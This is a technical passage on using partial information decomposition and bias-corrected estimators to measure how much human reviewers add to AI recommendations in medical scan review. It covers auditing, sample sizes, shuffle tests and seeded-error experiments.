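Bertschinger and colleagues' decision-based definition of unique information rests on the Blackwell order, which ranks sources by how useful they are. As Kolchinsky (2026) explains in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, one source ranks at least as high as another if someone who has it can simulate the other by adding noise, without further information about the truth. Equivalently, the other source never leads to better results, whatever the decision.

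The careful reviewer's reports are wrong on 14% of scans and the AI's flags on 20%. Reversing one in twelve of the reports at random would raise their error rate to 20%, with the errors spread evenly over bleeds and non-bleeds. The altered reports would then have the same statistical relationship to the truth as the flags. A doctor who has the original reports therefore has no reason to switch to the flags.

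The formula of Bertschinger and colleagues, usually called BROJA after its five authors' initials, is

U_D = min_Q I_Q(Y;D|A)

Q ranges over all joint distributions in which the pairs (Y,A) and (Y,D) have the same probabilities as in the log. The calculation keeps the AI's and the reviewer's error rates fixed, varies how often their errors coincide, and takes the smallest resulting value of the added information.

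This explains why BROJA and minimum mutual information agree on all four reviewers. If D can be simulated from A, then in one of the permitted distributions D is just A with noise added. D then adds nothing for someone who knows A, so U_D is zero and R equals I(Y;D). Noise cannot create information, so I(Y;D) is no larger than I(Y;A), and minimum mutual information gives the same R. The same argument works with A and D exchanged. In the four-reviewer example, errors fall evenly on bleeds and non-bleeds, so random reversals can always turn the better source into the worse one. The two formulas disagree when neither source can be simulated from the other.

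The main objection to BROJA is that its redundant and unique parts depend only on how each source relates to the truth. For example, two reviewers and the AI they work with might each be right on 90% of scans, with all errors evenly spread. One reviewer copies the AI, and the other's errors are independent of it. The copier adds 0 bits of information about the truth beyond the AI's output, and the independent reviewer adds 0.211 bit. BROJA gives both reviewers 0.531 bit of redundant information and no unique information, so the difference appears only in the synergistic part. This is awkward for oversight because an auditor wants to know whether a reviewer's judgement is independent.

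Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, reject the assumption for a related reason. If the target is whether two coins land differently, each coin alone is unrelated to it. A model built only from each coin's relation to the target would allow both coins to show heads while the target is "different", which can't happen. According to Liardi and colleagues, other critics think BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between the sources.

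### Single cases, simplified models and disclosure

Pointwise formulas work on individual cases before averaging. The pointwise information i(a;y) = log₂ [ p(y|a) / p(y) ] is positive when the recommendation a made the correct answer y more probable and negative when it was misleading. Ince's I_ccs, short for common change in surprisal, computes the overlap in each case:

c = i(a;y) + i(d;y) − i(a,d;y)

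I_ccs keeps c only if c and the three terms on the right all have the same sign, so that both sources inform or both mislead. Otherwise it sets c to zero. R is the average of the results. The probabilities come from the least structured distribution that matches the log for every pair of variables. I_ccs was meant to measure shared content, and it gives zero redundancy on the bleed-and-fracture example. Its drawbacks are that parts can be negative, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the result jump, and adding a source can increase the redundancy. Kolchinsky gives an example of the last drawback, where two sources have no redundant information until a third is added.

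Makkeh and colleagues' shared-exclusions formula uses a different idea. Suppose someone learns that at least one of the statements "A = a" and "D = d" is true, but not which. Redundant information is what this tells them about Y:

R = Σ p(y,a,d) log₂ [ p(y | A=a or D=d) / p(y) ]

The result changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the formula extends to any number of sources. However, it gives 0.415 bit of redundant information in the bleed-and-fracture example, and its parts can also be negative.

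Defenders of pointwise formulas interpret a negative part as misinformation. Negative parts can mislead an auditor. Shared exclusions gives the whimsical reviewer, who added nothing, −0.069 bit of unique information and +0.069 bit of synergistic information. The two correctly sum to zero, but an auditor who looked only at the synergistic part would credit the reviewer with a contribution they did not make.

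The dependency-constraint formula, I_dep, by James and colleagues, compares simplified models of the log. A model includes some of the observed links between pairs of variables and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The unique information of D is the smallest gain in information about Y from adding the link between D and Y to any model that lacks it. Liardi and colleagues give a short form:

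U_D = min{ I₁(Y;D|A), I₂(Y;D|A) }

The first model has the links between Y and A and between Y and D, and the second also has the link between A and D. For the suspicious reviewer, the two values are 0.182 and 0.087 bit, so the unique part is the smaller, 0.087 bit. This is all the information the reviewer added, whereas BROJA and minimum mutual information both give zero. I_dep accounts for how often the reviewer and the AI agree, which BROJA ignores, but it can assign unique information to reports that would not help any decision-maker more than the flags would.

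Synergistic disclosure, by Rosas and colleagues, starts from the synergistic part and draws on research into data privacy. Consider any signal V that someone could compute from A and D together, perhaps with added noise, and that reveals nothing about A alone and nothing about D alone. Then

S = max_V I(V;Y)

Disclosure belongs to a different scheme from Williams and Beer's, so the three equations do not tie this S to a redundant part. It is zero for all four reviewers because the only permitted signal in that example is whether the reviewer agreed with the AI, or a noisy version of it, and agreement alone does not reveal whether the patient has a bleed. An auditor who took zero disclosure as a sign of rubber-stamping would therefore wrongly accuse both the careful and the suspicious reviewer. In the bleed-and-fracture example, disclosure is a full bit because whether the two answers match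 cannot be learned from either source alone.

### A sign-off rule as an AND gate

Suppose an action goes ahead only if the AI recommends it and the human approves it, a rule known as an AND gate. Let the AI's recommendation A and the human's approval H be independent fair coin tosses. The target is the final decision D, so the example measures influence on the decision, not its quality.

The action goes ahead a quarter of the time, so D has an entropy of 0.811 bit. A and H together determine D, and either one alone gives 0.311 bit about it. A "no" from either means the action does not go ahead, and a "yes" leaves even odds, so the uncertainty remaining after learning one of them is 0.5 bit on average. If A is already known, H adds 0.5 bit on average, because it gives one bit in the half of cases where the AI recommends the action and nothing in the rest.

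| Formula | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero overlap | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| I_ccs | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| I_min, minimum mutual information, BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Synergistic disclosure | – | – | 0.311 |

The disclosure value comes from the best signal that reveals nothing about A alone or H alone, which is whether they match. The action is always blocked when they differ and has even odds of being blocked when they match, so the signal gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit. Shared exclusions happens to give the same synergistic part through a different calculation.

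In every row except the last, the human's unique part and the synergistic part sum to 0.5 bit, and the synergistic part exceeds the redundant part by 0.189 bit. The dispute is over whether the 0.311 bit that each source gives alone is the same information.

Under I_ccs, redundancy comes only from the quarter of cases where both the AI and the human refuse, and either refusal alone would have blocked the action. Knowing of one refusal raises the probability that the action is blocked by a factor of 4/3, which corresponds to 0.415 bit. A quarter of that gives a redundancy of 0.104 bit. This seems closest to what an engineer means by redundant safeguards. BROJA's 0.311 bit is harder to interpret. It comes from a distribution in which the human always agrees with the AI, and both approved a third of the blocked actions, even though the sign-off rule never blocks an action that both approve.

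Three of the formulas therefore assign the human no unique influence over the decision, even though the human can always veto it. This result comes from the formulas, so it would be wrong to report it as a finding about the human.

In practice, reviewers rarely approve and reject equally often. If the human approved 97% of cases whatever the AI recommended, H would add only 0.097 bit of information for someone who already knows A.

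### A reviewer who only clears flags

Most of the disagreement so far has come from cases in which the two sources have equal error rates. The formulas disagree more when errors fall unevenly. In a set of 1,000 scans, 500 show a bleed. This time the AI flags 450 of the bleeds and 150 scans without one, so it is wrong on 200. The reviewer only removes flags, clearing 100 from false alarms and 100 from real bleeds.

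The signed reports are positive on 350 bleeds and 50 non-bleeds, so they are also wrong on 200 scans. As with the suspicious reviewer, accuracy is 80% before and after the review, and half of the overrides are right. The only difference is that this reviewer's overrides all go in one direction, while the suspicious reviewer's went in both.

Neither source can now be simulated from the other. The chance of a bleed is 87.5% after a positive report but only 75% after a flag, so a surgeon who operates only when the chance is above 85% could act on the report alone but not on the flag alone. The chance is 12.5% without a flag and 25% after a negative report, so a doctor who sends patients home only when it is below 15% would rather have the flag.

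The flags and the reports each give 0.296 bits of information about the truth, and together they give 0.365 bits, so the review adds 0.069 bits. The next table compares this reviewer with the suspicious one.

| Formula | Suspicious: unique | Suspicious: synergistic | Clearing: unique | Clearing: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.069 |
| I_min | 0 | 0.087 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
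| BROJA | 0 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0 |
| I_dep | 0.087 | 0 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | −0.031 | 0.118 | −0.014 | 0.083 |
| I_ccs | −0.042 | 0.129 | −0.014 | 0.083 |

Minimum mutual information depends only on the two amounts, both 0.296 bit, so it leaves nothing unique. I_min treats bleeds and non-bleeds separately. The flags give 0.326 bit about bleeds and the reports give 0.265 bit, and for non-bleeds the figures are reversed. The smaller amount is 0.265 bit in both cases, which leaves 0.031 bit unique to the reports.

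BROJA assigns all of the added information to the unique part because the logged distribution has the least added information of any distribution with the same error rates. If the reviewer cleared the same number of true and false flags but also added a few new ones, while keeping both error rates the same, the flag and the report together would carry more information.

For the same 1,000 scans, the human's unique share of the added information is thus 100%, 44%, 0% or, under the pointwise formulas, about −20%, depending on the definition.

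Kolchinsky's own decomposition gives yet another result for this reviewer. It defines redundant information as the most information that a source can contain if it can be simulated from A alone and from D alone. Here that source is wrong on 25% of bleeds and 25% of non-bleeds. Randomly deleting one in six of the flags produces it, as does randomly turning one in six of the negative reports positive. It contains 0.189 bit, so the part unique to the reports is 0.107 bit.

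If the three equations held, the synergistic part would now have to be −0.038 bit. Gomes and Figueiredo also found a negative synergistic part, −0.251 bit, in a slightly altered version of the copying example, and they consider it meaningless. Kolchinsky avoids negative values by giving up the equations. The synergistic part is then the same as BROJA's, which is zero here, and the unique and synergistic parts sum to 0.107 bit, although the reviewer added only 0.069 bit. An auditor who uses this version has to report the added information separately, because the parts no longer sum to it.

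### What no formula can satisfy

A better formula cannot resolve all of this disagreement, because several reasonable requirements contradict each other. Some of the contradictions arise only with three sources. An AI and one reviewer are two sources, and a second reviewer adds a third, as when two people separately verify a biometric match under the AI Act. It therefore matters which contradictions already apply with a single reviewer.

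One impossibility result that applies to a single reviewer concerns targets with several components. Mutual information obeys a chain rule for such targets, so the information about a pair of facts is the information about the first plus the information about the second given the first. Liardi and colleagues prove that redundant information cannot obey such a rule and also meet Williams and Beer's basic requirements. These are that the order of the sources makes no difference, that a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy and leaves it unchanged if the new source already determines one of the others. Liardi and colleagues note that Matthias and colleagues reached the same result independently.

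The proof uses two fair coins as sources. The target is the first coin together with a note of whether the two coins differ.

- Begin with the note. Neither coin alone says anything about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once one knows the note, each coin reveals the other, so both give the first coin's value, and the redundancy is one bit.
- Begin with the first coin. The second coin says nothing about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once one knows the first coin, it has nothing further to offer as a source, so the redundancy is zero again.

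The redundant parts add up to one bit in one order and zero in the other, so an auditor of a review log cannot decompose "is there a bleed?" and "is it urgent?" separately and then sum their redundant parts.

A second contradiction for a single reviewer concerns the AND gate. Suppose a formula gives no redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources, never gives less redundancy when the target becomes more detailed, and never gives a negative amount. The decision D in the sign-off rule is a less detailed version of the pair (A,H), so its redundancy must be zero. Any formula that gives the AND gate some redundancy must therefore break at least one of these requirements. BROJA and I_dep break the one about detail, so recording a target in more detail can lower the redundancy they give.

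The best-known impossibility result, found by Rauh and colleagues, needs three sources. Matthias and colleagues later showed that it holds under weaker assumptions. In the example, two sources are fair coin flips, the third records whether they differ, and the target is all three. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains two bits. Each pair of sources is independent, and the target is equivalent to a copy of that pair, so under the weak form of the identity property no pair has any redundant information. Each source therefore has one bit that it shares with neither of the others. These add up to three bits, but the target contains only two, so some part of the decomposition must be negative.

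I_min and minimum mutual information avoid the contradiction by keeping every part nonnegative without satisfying the identity property, while the pointwise formulas allow negative parts. A third option, which Liardi and colleagues think worth investigating, is to let the result depend on how the target is labelled. They also list another contradiction, again for three or more sources, between nonnegative parts and a redundancy that stays the same when the target and a source swap places.

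Larger panels have further problems. Van Santen and colleagues report that Lyu and colleagues showed that, with four or more sources, no decomposition built on Williams and Beer's scheme is consistent across all subsets of the sources. The number of parts grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. BROJA and I_dep do not give a full decomposition for more than two sources.

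An auditor can still analyse a panel by merging its members' decisions into a single source and comparing that source with the AI. All the two-source results then apply, but the analysis doesn't measure what individual members contribute. The auditor could instead compare one member with everyone else, including the AI, but minimum mutual information is misleading here. Van Santen and colleagues show that it sets the member's unique information to zero whenever the merged group is at least as informative as that member, which it nearly always is. Every member of a panel of excellent reviewers could therefore score zero.

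The problem is less severe with a single reviewer. Liardi and colleagues encoded 20 proposed properties in an automatic theorem prover and found that, if we keep Williams and Beer's requirements, the known contradictions rule out only the chain rule for two sources. No existing formula satisfies the other 19. BROJA satisfies 16 properties, more than any other formula, but this count doesn't show which properties matter for oversight.

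### Conclusions about a reviewer that survive

If the added information is zero, the unique and synergistic parts are zero under all the nonnegative formulas that keep the three equations, and also in Kolchinsky's decomposition. Disclosure is zero too, because when D adds nothing to A, a signal that is independent of A carries no information about Y. So the copier and the whimsical reviewer get no credit under any of these measures. With a pointwise formula, the two parts can be nonzero and cancel, so an auditor should look only at their sum.

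If the signed reports carry more information about the truth than the flags do, the reviewer contributed at least I(Y;D) − I(Y;A) of unique information under any of the nonnegative formulas. For the careful reviewer, this difference is 0.138 bit. If the added information is larger than I(Y;D), some of it must be synergistic. For example, when the human has a veto in the AND gate and D is the target, H adds 0.5 bit but gives only 0.311 bit alone.

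Claims about what kind of information a reviewer adds are much less reliable when the reports are no more informative than the flags. For both the suspicious reviewer and the clearing reviewer, depending on the formula, it is correct to say either that the human contributed nothing unique or that the contribution was entirely unique. A percentage share also depends on the formula. Anyone who reports a share should choose the formula before seeing the log, name it, and give the lower and upper limits of the unique part alongside the share.

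For these reviewers, it is more useful to report the patient's chance of a bleed for each combination of flag and signature. That chance is 87.5% when the clearing reviewer leaves a flag in place and 50% when the reviewer removes one. A hospital that treats patients whose flags were removed as healthy will miss 100 bleeds in every 1,000 scans.

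## Estimation bias in a finite record of decisions

Every value so far came from exact proportions, such as an AI that is wrong on one scan in five. An auditor has only a sample of decisions and must estimate the proportions from it. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The resulting estimate tends to be positive even when the true information is zero, and this bias is largest for the synergistic part.

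### How luck turns into bits

Suppose the whimsical reviewer gets 50 flagged scans, 10 of which are false alarms, and overrides five of the 50 at random. The true added information is zero. On average, one of the five overridden scans is a false alarm. When exactly one is, the plug-in estimate is also zero, but that happens in only 43% of such sets of scans. If the reviewer overrides two false alarms, the estimate is 0.017 bit. If the reviewer overrides none, it is 0.034 bit, because missing every false alarm also makes the overrides look related to the truth. The estimate can't fall below zero, so the errors can't cancel out, and over many such sets it averages 0.018 bit.

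*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains why plug-in estimates of information are generally too high. Random variation makes observed frequencies less even than the true probabilities, so plug-in entropies are too low. The error is larger for conditional entropies, which are estimated from smaller groups of cases. Information is an entropy minus a conditional entropy, so the larger underestimate in the second term raises the result.

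They also give a first-order approximation of the bias. For two variables Y and D that can occur in every combination, it is (|Y| − 1)(|D| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where |Y| is the number of values Y can take and N is the number of cases. Added information is an average over the groups that share a recommendation. A smaller group has a larger bias but a smaller weight, and the two effects cancel, so every group contributes the same amount:

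Bias of I(Y;D|A) ≈ |A| (|Y| − 1)(|D| − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 500 cases and yes-or-no labels, this is 0.003 bit, small beside the careful reviewer's 0.140 bit. With 500 cases and ten classes, it is 1.17 bits, which is unusable as a correction because the formula holds only when every possible combination of Y, A and D occurs many times. Ten classes make 1,000 combinations, so 500 cases leave at least half of them empty, and in practice most. If the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, even a perfect reviewer could add only 1.36 bits, and subtracting 1.17 bits would leave 0.19 bit.

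The copier is an exception because their decision never varies within a group, which makes the estimate exactly zero however short the log is. The bias therefore can't make a pure rubber-stamper look useful, but it does overstate the contribution of anyone who occasionally overrides without looking at the case.

An auditor can allow for this with a significance test. If the reviewer adds nothing, 2N ln 2 times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution whose mean matches the bias formula. For yes-or-no labels and 500 cases, 95% of logs from a reviewer who decides on a whim give an estimate below 0.009 bit. According to *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017), the approximation needs some cases in every combination of values. For the two-variable version, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional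 Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) states that the chi-square result holds only when the variables are independent. The test can thus show that a reviewer adds something, but not how precise the estimated amount is.

### Why the synergistic part suffers most

The synergistic part is the information that A and D give together minus other estimates. Riedl and Rosas warn that errors compound in such a residual and that the plug-in bias inflates it.

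The bias formula gives different errors for different parts of the decomposition. With 500 cases and yes-or-no labels, I(Y;A,D) is too high by about 0.0043 bit, while I(Y;A) and I(Y;D) are each too high by about 0.0014 bit. Under minimum mutual information, the synergistic part is the joint value minus the larger single-source value, so it is too high by about 0.0029 bit. The redundant part is too high by about 0.0014 bit. The unique part is one single-source value minus the other, so most of the bias cancels.

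That cancellation fails for the suspicious reviewer, whose true unique information is zero, because the estimate cannot be negative. In about half of all logs, chance makes the reports look slightly better than the flags, so the reviewer's estimated unique information is slightly above zero.

As the number of classes increases, the bias of the synergistic part grows faster than that of the redundant part. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that the synergistic bias grows in proportion to |Y| × |A| × |D| / N when both sources have the same number of values. The redundant bias grows at most in proportion to |Y| × |A| / N. The joint information requires an estimate of the whole three-way table, whereas each source's own information requires only a two-way table.

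They simulated the spike counts of two neurons responding to different stimuli, so that they knew the true decomposition. They then computed plug-in estimates from samples of various sizes and averaged over 100 repetitions. With tens of samples, the bias could be as large as the quantity being estimated. It was worst when the sources carried little information, as is the case for an overseer who rarely contributes. In some simulations the redundant part was larger than the synergistic part, but estimates from small samples reversed the order. The results held for BROJA, I_min and minimum mutual information. They did not test the pointwise formulas.

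The same problem appeared in three sets of real recordings from animals, where the plug-in estimate of the synergistic part exceeded the corrected value by roughly 60%, 200% and 800%. One set covered 6,209 pairs of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, averaging 140 trials per session. In that set, the plug-in estimate of the synergistic part was larger than that of the redundant part, but all three of the group's corrections reversed the order.

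The most convincing check used brain activity recorded just before a picture appeared. That activity can't contain information about a picture not yet shown, but plug-in estimates of that information were above zero, including the estimate of synergistic information. The corrections removed this false information. An auditor can build a similar check by pairing each decision with the correct answer from an unrelated case.

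Lorenz and colleagues recommend more than 4 × |Y| × |A|² cases, again assuming that both sources have the same number of values. That is 32 cases for yes-or-no labels and 4,000 for ten classes. Thirty-two is too few for a review log, because overrides and AI errors are rare, whereas Lorenz and colleagues sorted spike counts into bins of nearly equal size. In 32 scans, an AI that is 80% accurate would make about six errors, and a reviewer who overrides 10% of recommendations would override about three. The rule also concerns the average error after correction, so the estimate from a single log can still be far off by chance.

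### Corrections and what they assume

The Miller–Madow and Panzeri–Treves corrections both subtract the first-order bias, but they count the possible combinations differently. Miller–Madow counts those that occur at least once in the log, which misses any that are possible but haven't occurred yet. Panzeri–Treves estimates the number with a Bayesian procedure. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) handles empty cells by replacing the full count with an effective number of degrees of freedom. All these corrections need enough cases for the first-order formula to hold.

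A corrected estimate can be negative, and an auditor who averages over many reviewers should keep the negative values. Replacing them with zero shrinks some underestimates but leaves the overestimates unchanged, which biases the average upward again.

The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek estimator is a Bayesian method that does not need a large sample. It starts by assuming that all values of the entropy, rather than all sets of probabilities, are about equally likely, and its estimate for a sparse table depends on that assumption. It takes more computation, but Ince and colleagues found it especially effective in a simulation of eight neurons. Riedl and Rosas recommend it, or the similar Archer–Park–Pillow estimator, for PID. It seems the best choice for a ten-class log, provided the auditor also reports the plug-in value so that readers can see how much the two estimates differ.

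Quadratic extrapolation uses the log itself to estimate the bias. The auditor computes the information from all the cases, from random halves and from random quarters, and fits the results to

I_plug-in = I_true + a/N + b/N²

The corrected estimate is the fitted value for infinite N. The correction assumes that the bias shrinks smoothly with N, so it fails if the quarters contain almost no overrides. In the simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, the corrected estimates of the synergistic part were still mostly too high.

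Lorenz and colleagues estimated the bias by randomly reassigning the target values across trials, which destroys the information, and recomputing the decomposition. They then subtracted the average over 20 shuffles from the original estimate. This assumes that the bias is the same with no information as with the actual amount. For discrete data, the bias is larger with no information, so the method is conservative and subtracts slightly too much. A synergistic part that is still positive after the correction is therefore good evidence of real synergy. Their preferred correction is a weighted average of the shuffling and extrapolation estimates, which err in opposite directions.

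To test whether the reviewer's added information is statistically significant, the auditor should shuffle the decisions D among cases with the same recommendation A. This preserves the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's override rate but breaks the link between overrides and errors, so the shuffled logs simulate a reviewer who overrides just as often but at random. Shuffling the correct answers across the whole log would also destroy the AI's accuracy, and so would not test the reviewer alone. If the real log gives more added information than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance overrides are an unlikely explanation.

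A test that compares the real log with shuffled logs works better without a bias correction. Ince and colleagues explain that the bias affects both kinds of log alike, while the correction adds random variation that makes a real effect harder to detect. An auditor needs the correction only to state how large the effect is.

If the sources are continuous scores instead of labels, a Gaussian decomposition has fewer quantities to estimate. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) proposed the first bias correction for Gaussian decompositions in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*. The bias of the joint information is known exactly in the Gaussian case, but how to divide it among the parts is not. They assumed that the union information (the two unique parts plus the redundant part) has the same percentage bias as the joint information. In their tests with ten-dimensional variables,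 the corrected values were close to the true ones, though they call the method heuristic.

Lorenz and colleagues found that this assumption fails, because the union information is much less biased than the joint information. In their simulations, the correction left errors as large as 30–40% of the true joint information, and they replaced it with corrections based on resampling and shuffling. The dispute matters little for yes-or-no approvals, which aren't Gaussian, but it would matter if the AI and the reviewer each gave a probability of a bleed and the target were a continuous measurement, such as the volume of blood.

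Merging labels often works better than any correction. In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) analysed a depression questionnaire from 154,291 UK Biobank participants. They merged the two rarest of four answers and dropped the question about suicidal thoughts because few people reported any. The synergistic share was nearly the same when they recomputed the decomposition with two, three and four answer levels (0.193, 0.188 and 0.190).

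An auditor can take a similar step with a ten-class log by recording whether the AI was right and whether the reviewer agreed with it in each case, while keeping the ten recommendation groups. The number of combinations falls from 1,000 to 40, and the first-order bias at 500 cases falls from 1.17 bits to 0.014 bit. The result cannot exceed the full added information, because it ignores which alternative the reviewer chose. Dropping a rare class is riskier here than in a questionnaire, since the rare class may be the dangerous one that justifies having a reviewer.

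### Cases from the same reviewer

These tests and corrections treat every case as an independent draw. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) makes the same assumption for a plug-in estimate of conditional mutual information. The estimate is used to check whether an algorithm's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute once the true outcome is known. Review logs usually violate the independence assumption because the same few people make many of the decisions.

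Suppose 100 AI errors are spread over five reviewers, 20 each, and a tenth of the variation in whether an error is caught comes from differences between the reviewers. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 100 errors provide as much information about reviewers in general as about 34 independent errors would.

Clustering can also make a log show information that no reviewer has. In a log of 1,000 scans, one reviewer gets 500 easy scans, on which the AI is never wrong, and approves everything. Another gets 500 hard scans, on which the AI is wrong 40% of the time, and overrides a random 40% of its recommendations. Neither reviewer can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. But all the overrides fall on hard scans, so 40% of the overridden recommendations are wrong, compared with 15% of the approved ones. If the errors and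 overrides fall evenly on bleeds and non-bleeds, the pooled log shows 0.040 bit of added information. The chi-square test's 5% threshold for 1,000 cases is about 0.004 bit, so under that test the result would count as overwhelming evidence of judgement.

The auditor can fix this by shuffling decisions only among cases with the same reviewer and recommendation. The shuffled logs then also yield about 0.040 bit, so the real log no longer differs noticeably from them. If each reviewer handles both easy and hard cases, the auditor should group by difficulty as well. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling in blocks when successive cases are related. This would apply to reviewers who become less careful during a session, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

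To estimate the margin of error, the auditor should resample whole reviewers instead of single cases. This clustered bootstrap draws reviewers at random with replacement, keeps all their cases, recomputes the added information and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects differences between reviewers. Averaging the results does not improve the estimate of the added information, because repeated cases make the plug-in bias worse. The method also needs a fair number of reviewers, since five reviewers allow only 126 different draws.

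### The ceiling set by the AI's accuracy

A reviewer can remove only the uncertainty about the correct answer that the recommendation leaves, so the added information, I(Y;D|A), cannot exceed Ent(Y|A). This limit does not depend on the reviewer, and a reviewer whose decision always equals the correct answer reaches it.

When labels are yes-or-no and the AI is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer it recommends, the ceiling depends only on the AI's accuracy. The table compares this ceiling with the information added by a reviewer who catches 80% of the AI's errors and never overrides a correct recommendation.

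| AI accuracy | Ceiling (bits) | Added information (bits) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.722 | 0.490 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.060 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.009 | 76% |

The reviewer is equally vigilant in every row, but the added information falls more than fiftyfold. Someone who looked only at the bits would conclude that oversight had collapsed when the AI had merely improved. An auditor should therefore report the share of the ceiling next to the bits. The share is 19% for the careful reviewer and 12% for the suspicious one.

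A reviewer's score depends on the choice of denominator. Riedl and Rosas suggest dividing by the entropy of the target or by the total information when comparing conditions, and Hourican and colleagues report shares of the target's entropy. For oversight, if the answers are equally likely and the AI is 99% accurate, dividing by Ent(Y) would still give even a perfect reviewer only 8%, while dividing by Ent(Y|A) gives that reviewer 100%.

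The share rises from 68% to 76% in the table even though the catch rate stays the same. It also becomes unstable when AI errors are rare, because the auditor must estimate the ceiling from the same few errors. If the log contains no AI errors, the added information and the ceiling are both zero, so the share is undefined.

Comparing the separate parts across hospitals or AI systems is harder still. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) took a simple Gaussian system and added noise to the target without changing how the sources related to it. Under minimum mutual information, the system went from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant, and dividing each part by the total information did not prevent the switch. An auditor could therefore see the proportions change because the scans were blurrier, even if the reviewers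 worked exactly as before. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues propose generating many random systems with the same total information and reporting where the real one ranks among them.

### How many AI errors a log must contain

A catch rate depends on the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the number of errors matters more than the length of the log. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches none. The better reviewer has a 0.2² = 4% chance of missing two errors in a row and a 0.8% chance of missing three, so three errors are enough to distinguish the two if the other reviewer never overrides anything.

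Three errors are too few in practice, because a careless reviewer may override some recommendations at random. Suppose such a reviewer overrides 10% of cases, and the auditor passes anyone who catches at least three errors out of six. The careless reviewer passes 1.6% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors fails 1.7% of the time. Six errors are therefore enough for this coarse distinction, but an organisation that tested 1,000 of the better reviewers would still wrongly fail about 17 of them.

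Finer distinctions require far more AI errors. Estimating a reviewer's catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 errors. Having an 80% chance of distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60% takes about 80 AI errors per reviewer. The more accurate the AI, the more cases are needed to collect that many errors.

| AI accuracy | Cases for a 95% chance of at least six errors | Cases that contain 62 errors on average |
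|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 310 |
| 99% | 1,050 | 6,200 |
| 99.9% | 10,500 | 62,000 |

All these figures assume that the auditor knows the correct answers and that the reviewer's catches are independent. For a single reviewer of a very accurate AI, an ordinary log may never contain enough errors, so the auditor would have to insert some, and more than one per reviewer. Anthropic's experiment gave each tester a single dangerous command. It measured the group's refusal rate precisely but could not classify any individual, since someone who catches 80% of such commands still approves one in five.

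### What to report

Riedl and Rosas list 14 items that a claim about synergistic information should cover, and most of them apply to a review log. An auditor should state the exact quantity, the target and sources, the redundancy measure, and a second measure from a different family that could give a different result. The auditor should also report the number of cases next to the number of possible label combinations, the effective sample size after allowing for related cases, the bias correction, and the null model, including what the shuffle preserves and destroys.

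They also ask analysts to run their software on small examples with known answers. In one of these, each source has its own separate bit of the target, as with the bleeds and fractures, so minimum mutual information and BROJA give different results. Software versions, code and random seeds belong in the report as well.

Reports on oversight also need to include the number of AI errors in the log and the ceiling Ent(Y|A). For the careful reviewer's 1,000 scans, the report would show that the reviewer caught 80 of 200 AI errors and overrode 20 correct recommendations. It would give the added information as 0.140 bit, or 19% of the ceiling, with an expected plug-in bias of about 0.001 bit.

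Riedl and Rosas present the items as questions rather than conditions, and want analysts to list any they can't answer. One question is whether a result is observational or interventional. An ordinary review log supports only the observational reading, because it does not show what would have happened to the same cases under a different reviewer or with no reviewer.

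## From statistical association to causal contribution

Two radiologists each sign reports on the same 1,000 scans, half of which show a bleed. An AI gives the correct answer for every scan, and every signed report matches its recommendation. One radiologist copies the AI, while the other ignores it and reaches the same answers by reading the scans, so their logs are identical.

Every quantity so far depends only on the frequencies in the log, so it has the same value for both radiologists, including the added information, which is zero, and every part of every decomposition. More data would not help, because the problem isn't sampling error. The logs can match even when the AI makes mistakes. If an artefact on 20 scans misleads both the AI and the reader, they make the same 20 mistakes, and the reader's log is still identical to the copier's. A recorded first reading may not help either,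 because a copier can read every scan well, write down the answer, and then sign whatever the AI proposes. H, A and D then agree on every line, as they do for the reader.

Suppose the hospital's software replaces the recommendation with the wrong answer on 50 randomly chosen scans. The copier signs all 50 errors and the reader signs none. The copier's added information is still zero, but the reader's is 0.286 bit, which is all the uncertainty that the altered recommendations leave. Both radiologists work as they did before, but the seeded errors create cases in which copying and reading lead to different reports.

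Extending the test's result to the other 950 scans is an inference. It is sound if the 50 scans are typical and the radiologists treat them like any others.

### Setting the recommendation by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a causal notation for this kind of manipulation. In it, do(A = flag) means that someone sets the recommendation to "flag", regardless of what the AI computed. P(D = bleed | do(A = flag)) is the probability that the signed report then records a bleed. The log gives a different quantity, P(D = bleed | A = flag), the share of flagged scans that the radiologist signed as a bleed.

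In the log, that share is 100% for both radiologists. If someone forces a flag onto a randomly chosen scan, the copier still signs "bleed" every time, but the reader signs it only half the time, because only half the scans show a bleed. Agreement in the log can therefore occur because the radiologist followed the flag or because the scan led the AI and the radiologist to the same answer.

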